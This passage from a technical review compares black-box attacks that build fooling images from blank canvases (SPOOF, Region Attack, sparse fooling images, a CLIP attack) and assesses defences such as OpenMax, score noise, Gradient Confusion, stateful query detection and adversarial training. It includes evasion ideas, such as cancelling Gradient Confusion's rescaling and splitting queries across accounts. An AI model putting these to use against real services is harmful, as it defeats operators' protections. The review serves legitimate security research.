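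Failed attacks don't account for all of this gap. Even if every failed attack on ResNet-50 ended with a score of zero, the successful ones would average only 83%. The success rate seems to count any image whose top label is the target, however low its score. Another attack that Gupta and colleagues ran succeeded on 65% of its targets, although the median confidence was 26%.

The budget partly explains the small share of changed pixels. A 224 by 224 image has 150,528 colour values, and 50,000 random picks reach only about 28% of them. The rest stay black regardless of the classifier's outputs.

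SPOOF also worked on handwritten digits. It reached 99.68% confidence on LeNet after changing 21.08% of the pixels, or about 165 out of 784.

### SPOOF's budget and Region Attack's average

SPOOF's budget of 50,000 queries is not directly comparable to Region Attack's average of 1,701, because Region Attack stops as soon as the target ranks first, while SPOOF keeps raising the target's score until it has used the whole budget. Gupta and colleagues do not report when each target first became the top label.

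Their results on ViT-B/16 give an upper limit on the queries needed to make the target the top label. Median confidence reached 95% after 13,700 queries, so at least half the targets were the top label by then, and some may have been much earlier. The 13,700 queries are eight times Region Attack's average, but they were measured on a different network with a much stricter goal. A direct comparison would run both attacks on one network and count the queries needed to reach the top label, then 50% confidence, then 95%.

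Gupta and colleagues describe the 2014 work as the only other fooling attack at the scale of ImageNet. They do not cite Du and colleagues, whose Region Attack had reached all 1,000 classes from a gray image seven years earlier. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) had described Region Attack as a completely new approach. Gupta and colleagues' claim is defensible only if a fooling attack has to aim for high confidence, which Region Attack does not do.

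### Black, white and random starts

Gupta and colleagues also started SPOOF from a white canvas and from random coloured pixels. The black canvas worked best. The white canvas also led to high confidence, but somewhat more slowly, and random pixels did worst.

The way SPOOF picks new values probably explains part of this. A random number between 0 and 1 differs from black or white by 1/2 on average, but from another random number by only 1/3. Trials therefore changed the random canvas less on average. This can't explain the gap between the black and white canvases, where the average change is the same.

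They did not test gray, which would be at a disadvantage under SPOOF's rule because the average change from 0.5 is only 0.25. Region Attack instead moves values up or down by a small fixed amount, so on a black canvas every downward step would have no effect. The ranking shows that the choice of blank canvas can matter, but it gives no reason to think that Du and colleagues should have started from black.

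### Sparse fooling images and six canvas colours

*Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2020) did include gray in a test. Its "sparse fooling images" consist of one flat colour with a few altered pixels.

A linear model with two classes shows why a few pixels can be enough. Suppose both classes have equal logits on a black canvas. For the target class to score 90%, its logit must exceed the other class's by ln 9, or about 2.2. If the attacker turns k values from 0 to 1, each must add 2.2/k to the difference on average, which is 0.44 for five values and 0.0035 for 630. Kumano and colleagues prove more general conditions for linear models, networks with one hidden layer and a kernel method.

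They search by differential evolution, keeping 500 candidates, each a list of pixel positions and colours. Each new candidate is made by adding half the difference between two candidates to a third, and it replaces an old one if the classifier gives it a higher score for the target class. Each image takes 3,000 rounds and about 1.5 million queries, far more than SPOOF's 50,000.

On CIFAR-10, Kumano and colleagues altered five of the 1,024 pixels and tried six canvas colours on three convolutional networks. The table averages their confidence figures over the ten target classes:

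| Canvas | VGG16 | NiN | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 99% | 83% | 50% |
| Gray | 94% | 67% | 68% |
| White | 93% | 64% | 42% |
| Red | 52% | 70% | 18% |
| Green | 63% | 47% | 10% |
| Blue | 34% | 52% | 29% |

Gray was best on ResNet50, second on VGG16 and third on NiN. Black did better than white on all three networks, as it did for SPOOF. So gray looks like a reasonable choice for an unknown network, though not clearly better than black.

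The label a classifier gives the plain canvas may also matter. ResNet50 classified plain green as "plane" with 99% confidence, and changing five pixels almost never moved it to another class. VGG16 classified plain red and plain blue as planes with similar confidence, and both were poor starting images. This fits the idea that an attack goes faster when it has no strong existing label to overcome. An attacker could check for a strong label with one query per colour before choosing a canvas.

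Some of the failures came from the search itself. On VGG16, a black-box search using differential evolution never turned a blue canvas into an image classified as "car", even with 125 altered pixels. Kumano and colleagues did find such images with a white-box method that imitates the network's internal response to a photograph of a car. But this method had no fixed limit on the number of altered pixels, so it doesn't show that 125 would have been enough.

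ImageNet was much harder. With five altered pixels and about 250,000 queries per target, almost every attack on ResNet50 failed, and dogs and cats were again among the hardest classes. One gray canvas with ten altered pixels scored 91% as a "centipede" in a search limited to about 30 million queries, so Gupta and colleagues are not quite right that the method produced no successful images on ImageNet.

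### The 2014 attacks on newer networks

Gupta and colleagues also re-ran both evolutionary searches from 2014, first at their original size and then with 50,000 queries per class. Each cell shows the success rate, with the median confidence in brackets.

| Attack | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN | 2,000 | 93.4% (90.8%) | 87.0% (51.6%) | 93.9% (79.5%) |
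| CPPN | 50,000 | 98.7% (99.2%) | 97.1% (81.8%) | 99.7% (92.4%) |
| Direct pixels | 8,000 | 65.4% (25.9%) | 81.3% (28.7%) | 100% (95.1%) |
| Direct pixels | 50,000 | 99.1% (99.9%) | 96.4% (79.5%) | 100% (99.5%) |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 89.1% (96.9%) | 96.0% (98.0%) | 100% (99.6%) |

With the same number of queries per class, SPOOF reached no more classes than the older attacks on either convolutional network, and on AlexNet the share it reached was about 10 percentage points lower. However, its median confidence on ResNet-50 was much higher.

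SPOOF's clearest advantage is speed. It took 0.58 hours on ResNet-50, while the CPPN search took 75 hours with the same number of queries. Even the original CPPN search, with only 2,000 queries per class, took 2.84 hours. The shorter running time would matter to someone with a copy of the network, but it would not save money for an attacker who pays per query.

SPOOF's figure is also the only one in the table that applies directly to an attacker with one target class, because SPOOF uses all 50,000 queries on one class, while the evolutionary searches divide theirs among all 1,000 classes.

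The original CPPN search used 2 million queries in total, close to the 1.7 million that Region Attack needed for 1,000 targets. The CPPN search reached 87% to 94% of the classes, and Region Attack reached 100%. However, none of the three networks the CPPN search was tested on was Inception V3, and it kept raising confidence after the target had become the top label. Region Attack also attacked each class separately, without sharing queries between classes.

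### Why the transformer was easier to fool

ViT-B/16 was easy to fool with attacks that change pixels independently. The direct search reached all 1,000 classes with 8,000 queries per class, but it missed about a third of the classes on AlexNet with the same number of queries. Gupta and colleagues suggest that regions containing only noise hold many images that the transformer classifies with high confidence.

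But some kinds of image fooled other networks more easily than ViT-B/16. Images from the original CPPN search reached a median confidence of 79.5% on ViT-B/16, compared with 90.8% on AlexNet. In tests by Krone and colleagues, Square Attack also needed more queries on ViT-B/16 than on Inception V3, although those were untargeted attacks on photographs. The transformer's weakness may be specific to scattered pixels and noise.

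Kumano and colleagues had attributed the success of sparse images to max pooling. Max pooling keeps only the strongest response in each small area and discards its exact position, so a few isolated pixels might trigger the same later features as a real object. In their tests on handwritten digits, a convolutional network was much easier to fool with max pooling than without it. Max pooling may make some networks more vulnerable, but SPOOF does not depend on it, since the attack reached every class on ViT-B/16, which has no max pooling.

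With one transformer and two convolutional networks, the experiment can't separate the effect of the design from that of the training.

### Retraining only the last layer

To test a defence, Gupta and colleagues gave each network a 1,001st class for fooling images. They used 10,000 images for training and 2,000 for validation, and after ten rounds the networks were as accurate on photographs as before. The table shows success rates before and after retraining:

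| Attack | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN | 2,000 both times | 93.4% → 90.9% | 87.0% → 82.3% | 93.9% → 93.2% |
| Direct pixels | 50,000 both times | 99.1% → 99.0% | 96.4% → 35.4% | 100% → 100% |
| SPOOF | 50,000, then 150,000 | 89.1% → 92.6% | 96.0% → 94.2% | 100% → 100% |

Retraining clearly helped in only one case, direct pixels on ResNet-50, where median confidence also fell from 79.5% to 2.6%. On AlexNet, SPOOF reached more classes after retraining, presumably because it had three times as many queries. Gupta and colleagues extended the budget because confidence was still rising at 50,000 queries. They report that retraining delayed SPOOF, but they did not run the original networks at 150,000 queries, so the final success rates do not show how much retraining helped.

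They conclude that retraining offers no meaningful resistance, which is a broader claim than their test supports. They tuned only the last layer of each network, and that layer can only reweight features that the earlier layers already compute. If a fooling image and a photograph of a maze produce nearly the same features, no choice of weights will separate them well.

The 2014 experiment suggests that how much of the network is retrained matters. In that experiment, training a whole new network cut the median confidence of new CPPN images to 11.7%. When Gupta and colleagues tuned only the last layer of the same type of network, with a similar number of fooling images, the median fell only from 90.8% to 84.0%. Other training details also differed, but a fair test of retraining would have to update the whole network.

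Even when retraining works better, its protection can depend on the canvas. Kumano and colleagues retrained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 four times, each time adding 5,000 new sparse images with black backgrounds. The success rate of new black-background attacks fell unevenly from 99% to 19%. When they attacked the final network from a white canvas, 99% of the attacks succeeded. A defender who trains only on images made from a black canvas may have little protection against an attack that starts from gray.

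### Tests on other models

No independent group appears to have published a replication of SPOOF. The newest network SPOOF tested, ViT-B/16, dates from 2020, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest image models of 2025.

The closest test on a different kind of model is the earlier attack on CLIP, which has no fixed list of classes. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) used the titles of ten famous paintings as captions. They started from a random latent code of 7,056 numbers and used CMA-ES to raise the lowest of the ten similarity scores. The search took about 558,000 queries, with 31 candidates in each of 18,000 rounds.

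The finished image scored between 0.32 and 0.38 for the ten titles, while the real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 for their own titles. So a black-box search can fool CLIP without starting from a photograph. But its query count can't be used to estimate how many queries SPOOF would need on CLIP, because matching ten captions at once is harder than reaching one class, and the search relied on a decoder trained on real images.

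## 2019 to 2026: Defences and how they bear on attacks from a blank image

Retraining a classifier's last layer with an extra class for fooling images did little to stop SPOOF. A service can also reject strange images, distort the scores it returns, watch for long runs of similar queries, or use a network trained to resist small changes to its input. Researchers have tested most of these defences only against attacks that start from photographs.

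### Rejecting images that contain no object

An out-of-distribution detector is designed to reject images unlike the ones in the classifier's training data. A plain gray or black image should be easy to reject without any neural network, because almost no photograph has the same value at every pixel.

The finished images also show obvious signs of the attack. In a Region Attack image made with a 64-pixel patch, nearly two-thirds of the pixels exactly match the pixel 64 places to their right. A typical SPOOF image on ResNet-50 is about 99% black. A few lines of code could check for either pattern, but an attacker who knew about the check could probably avoid it by adding fixed noise to the starting image.

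Many detectors rely on the network's own outputs, which the attack is designed to change. The simplest rejects an image if its top score is below a threshold. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) gives 38% as the threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet photographs, for both ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The median SPOOF image of Gupta and colleagues scored 98% on ResNet-50, so it would pass easily. Some Region Attack images might be rejected, because that attack doesn't aim for a high score.

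Bitterwolf and colleagues tested eleven detection methods and found that many of the more elaborate ones did not consistently beat the simple threshold. A surprising number also struggled with artificial images meant to be easy, such as ones imitating a camera failure, especially methods that did well on photographs. A detector that does well on unfamiliar photographs therefore may not reject a blank image.

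### A "none of these" answer

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduced OpenMax, which replaces the softmax and adds an "unknown" class without training on fooling images. It is based on the observation that the logits of related classes usually rise together. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for other sharks, but a fooling image may raise only the logit for "hammerhead", because the search rewards nothing else.

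For each class, OpenMax stores the average logits of the training photographs that the network labels correctly. It also fits a probability curve to the 20 largest distances between those photographs and their average. The curve shows how unusual a new image's distance is. With made-up logits for three classes:

| Image | Hammerhead | Great white | Baseball | Distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
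| Average hammerhead photograph | 12 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| New hammerhead photograph | 11 | 8 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Fooling image | 14 | 2 | 1 | 7.3 |

If the curve gives the fooling image a 90% chance of being an outlier, OpenMax lowers its hammerhead logit from 14 to 1.4 and gives the remaining 12.6 to "unknown", which then wins. (The full method adjusts the ten highest classes.)

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet with 50,000 ordinary photographs, 15,000 photographs of unfamiliar classes and 15,000 of the fooling images from 2014. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than a softmax with the best threshold. But the fooling images had been made against networks without OpenMax, so the test did not measure how well OpenMax resists an attacker who searches for images that fool it.

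Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, tested OpenMax on GoogLeNet with white-box access. They started from two images of random noise, which OpenMax labelled "unknown", and tried to reach each of the 1,000 classes within 500 steps. Raising the target's logit and lowering all the others reached 79.3% of the classes from one image and 75.3% from the other. With an ordinary softmax, the same method reached at least 99%.

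A second method imitated the target class's average logits and succeeded for about 95% of the classes despite OpenMax. An attacker needs photographs of the target class to compute that average, so the first method is closer to what an attacker without them could do. Neither result shows how many queries a black-box attacker would need. The nearest evidence is that Du and colleagues needed 1,500 queries to get the label "non-animal" from Baidu.

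Starting from noise may still make an attack easier to detect. *Recognition Awareness* (2021) tested several methods for recognizing unfamiliar images. One accurately identified fooling images generated from random noise, but none effectively detected adversarial images generated from photographs by the same process. The paper suggests that the noise background makes the fooling images too easy to detect. An input-free attacker who can find any photograph may therefore do better to start from it, even if that takes more queries.

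### Adding noise to the answers

A service can also accept every image but return inexact scores. In the earlier two-pixel example, the NES attacker sent four images and recovered the true gradient, (0.3, −0.1). Suppose the service now adds a random error to each score, and the errors happen to be 0.03 up or down:

| Direction | True scores | Returned scores | Returned difference |
|---|---|---|---|
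| (1, −1) | 0.34 and 0.26 | 0.31 and 0.29 | 0.02 |
| (1, 1) | 0.32 and 0.28 | 0.35 and 0.25 | 0.10 |

The estimate becomes

ĝ = [0.02 × (1, −1) + 0.10 × (1, 1)] / 0.4 = (0.3, 0.2),

so the attacker moves the second pixel the wrong way. Sending each image k times and averaging the answers divides the typical error by √k. To cut it from 0.03 to 0.003, the attacker needs 100 answers per image, or 400 queries instead of 4.

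On a full-sized image the attacker can tolerate more noise, because the estimate is already very rough. If D is the typical difference between two paired scores and τ is the typical error in each score, the noise multiplies the variance of each estimated slope by about 1 + 2τ²/D². When τ equals D, the variance triples. If the score is nearly linear, the attack then needs √3 ≈ 1.7 times as many steps at the same number of queries per step. When τ is ten times D, it needs about 14 times as many.

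Random error in the returned scores hinders an attack from a blank image most at the start. With 1,000 classes, the target class's score begins at around 0.001, so a random error of 0.001 is as large as the score itself and far larger than the differences the attacker has to measure.

SPOOF should be even more sensitive, because by the earlier estimate each useful change raises the target's logit by only about 0.017 relative to the rest. One published defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every logit. Against that defence, SPOOF would make the right choice about 50.5% of the time if it queried both the old and new images again for each comparison. To get five out of six choices right, it would have to average about 7,000 answers per image. Nobody appears to have tried this.

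### Gradient Confusion

Averaging the scores from repeated queries works against random noise because the errors cancel. The defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) always returns the same altered scores for the same image, so repeating a query gives the attacker no new information.

Let f be the gap between the highest and second-highest scores, which an untargeted attacker tries to close. The defence looks for altered scores whose gap, f̃, appears to change in a different direction. It tries to make the inner product

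∇f(x) · ∇f̃(x)

as small as possible, ideally negative, while changing the scores by at most 0.5 in total. The top label stays the same. To do this, the service computes how every logit responds to every pixel, which adds about 15% to the time per image.

Javeri and colleagues tested the defence and several older ones with untargeted attacks on photographs. These are the success rates for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, with a bound of 0.05 and a limit of 1,000 queries.

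| Defence | Bandit, CIFAR-10 | Square Attack, CIFAR-10 | Bandit, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 99.4% | 76.5% |
| Noise on the image | 41.5% | 80.5% | 25.1% |
| Noise on the logits | 47.7% | 64.1% | 69.2% |
| AAA | 38.1% | 43.4% | 22.3% |
| Gradient Confusion | 28.1% | 30.7% | 21.9% |

AAA ("Adversarial Attack on Attackers") is an older defence that alters the scores so that an attack's progress looks like failure. On ViT-B/16, it did better than Gradient Confusion against three of the five attacks. It was weaker against an adaptive attack that reverses direction when progress stalls. That attack succeeded on 40.5% of photographs against AAA and 30.1% against Gradient Confusion.

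The Square Attack runs that beat Gradient Confusion on CIFAR-10 took 11 queries on average, compared with 112 without a defence. Most of these were probably lucky early guesses, while attacks that needed guidance from the scores failed. A targeted attack from a gray image can rarely succeed by luck, so misleading scores could hinder it more.

But this version of the defence misleads attackers about the gap between the top two classes, while an attacker starting from gray tracks the score of a target class that may rank 700th. On ImageNet, the defence optimizes only 20 of the 1,000 scores, then rescales all of them to add up to 1. If the target is not among those 20, the attacker could divide the target's score by that of another class outside the 20, which cancels the rescaling and recovers the exact ratio of their original scores. This would have to be tested, but it suggests that a defence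 designed for untargeted attacks may offer little protection against targeted ones.

The measured change in direction also seems modest. The average angle between the true and apparent gradients was about 25 to 28 degrees for ten CIFAR-10 images, and the angle was near 50 degrees for many ImageNet queries. Even at 50 degrees, a step along the apparent gradient is 64% as effective as one along the true gradient (the cosine of the angle). Under the defence's theory, small random trials would give a wrong decision about 28% of the time at that angle. Either effect would slow an attack, but the experiment allowed only 1,000 queries, so it can't show whether a slowed attack would eventually succeed.

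The defence also distorts the scores that honest users receive. These scores differed from the true ones by 0.58 in total on average, twice as much as with AAA. This exceeds the stated limit of 0.5, perhaps because the defence rescales the scores after optimizing them. The defence keeps the top label the same, so it does not affect users or attackers who rely only on that label.

### Detecting the search itself

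Most detectors of adversarial examples judge one finished image at a time. *AdvQDet* (2024) points out that they were designed mostly for white-box attacks and can't catch the intermediate queries of a black-box attack. A service can look for those queries by recording what each user sends.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), by Chen, Carlini and Wagner, describes the basic method:

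1. Store each user's recent queries.
2. Use a neural network to turn each image into a short list of numbers, so that similar-looking images get similar lists.
3. Measure the average distance from a new query to its nearest neighbours in the store.
4. Flag the query if that distance is below a threshold. The service can then clear the store and ban the user, perhaps after a random delay so that the attacker can't tell which query gave the attack away.

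They set the threshold so that random training photographs would trigger it only 0.1% of the time. If honest queries triggered it at the same rate, a service with a million queries a day would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them. Some honest users also send near-duplicates, such as stills from a security camera.

Query attacks are easy to recognize by comparing queries because they rely on small differences between images. With NES noise of 0.001, two noisy copies of the same image typically differ by 0.0014 per value, about a third of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Consecutive SPOOF queries differ in at most two of 150,528 colour values. Even the first and last images of a Region Attack run are fairly similar, with a typical difference of 12 steps out of 255 in its fastest setting.

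Attacks that start from a blank image are easier still to detect. When an attack starts from a photograph, the image is new to the service, so a detector has to wait for several similar queries. There are few plain canvases, so the service could store them permanently and flag an attack at its first query, even from a new account. An attacker could avoid being flagged that early by starting from a random pattern, but the later queries would still resemble one another.

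*Blacklight* (2020) criticizes the 2019 detector for working only on small images and for catching few of an attack's queries, because it deletes its stored queries after each detection. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) explains that a detector needing k earlier queries can raise at most one alarm per k + 1 queries. If k is 50 and each alarm leads to a ban, an average Region Attack run of 1,701 queries would need 34 accounts. That might stop a casual attacker, but probably not someone who can create accounts automatically.

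Some later systems compare hashes of rounded pixel values. These short codes often stay the same after tiny changes to an image. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), defences such as Blacklight have cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%. Attacks adapted to such systems have since weakened them, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that some label-only attacks can bypass Blacklight.

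No published tests of these detectors against Region Attack or SPOOF appear to exist. There is still stronger reason to expect the detectors to work than the other defences, because that reason depends on how the attacks search, not on what the starting image shows.

### Training the network to resist small changes

Adversarial training changes the classifier itself. During training, the developer repeatedly searches for small changes that make the network mislabel its training photographs, then trains it to label the altered photographs correctly.

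Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, tested how adversarial training affects black-box attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The attacks were untargeted, with a bound of 4/255. Square Attack succeeded on 79.0% of photographs against an ordinary ResNet-50 and on 16.1% against an adversarially trained one. Against four much larger networks with more elaborate training, it succeeded on 8.6% to 8.9%.

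Many of the photographs that survived Square Attack were still vulnerable. AutoAttack, a standard white-box attack, succeeded on 43.8% of photographs against the same adversarially trained ResNet-50. Square Attack's success rate is therefore low partly because it missed adversarial images that exist, and a better query attack or a larger budget might find more of them.

Adversarial training gives no guarantee against an attacker who has no perturbation bound. It trains the network to keep its label within a small distance of real photographs, such as 4/255. A gray canvas is much farther than that from an ordinary photograph, so the training doesn't constrain the network's output around it. The theorem of Hein and colleagues also still applies, because it depends on the network's structure, and adversarial training changes only the weights. In the tests by Djilani and colleagues, the gap between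 the ordinary and the robust ResNet-50 narrowed when they raised the bound to 16/255 and doubled the budget of the query attacks.

The training might still slow a blank-start attack. If scores change more gradually around gray images as well, each step will gain less. An attacker without a bound can keep changing the image, but may have to change it much more than on Inception V3. Running Region Attack on an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 would show how large the effect is.

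### Limiting scores, prices and query rates

The simplest defence is to return fewer scores or round them. Rounding barely affects honest users. At four decimals, it would hide SPOOF's typical first gain, from 0.001000 to 0.001017, so the attack would discard the change. An NES attacker could respond with larger noise, which produces larger score differences but a less accurate gradient, so rounding would probably slow that attack without stopping it.

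Query prices are a weak obstacle to a single attack. At the $1.20 per thousand queries that Du and colleagues quoted in 2018, an average Region Attack run with full scores would cost about $2, and SPOOF's 50,000 queries would cost $60. Rate limits can be a stronger obstacle, since at 100 queries a day per account the same attacks would take 17 days and 500 days. An attacker could shorten these times by splitting the queries among many accounts, unless the service also compared queries across accounts.
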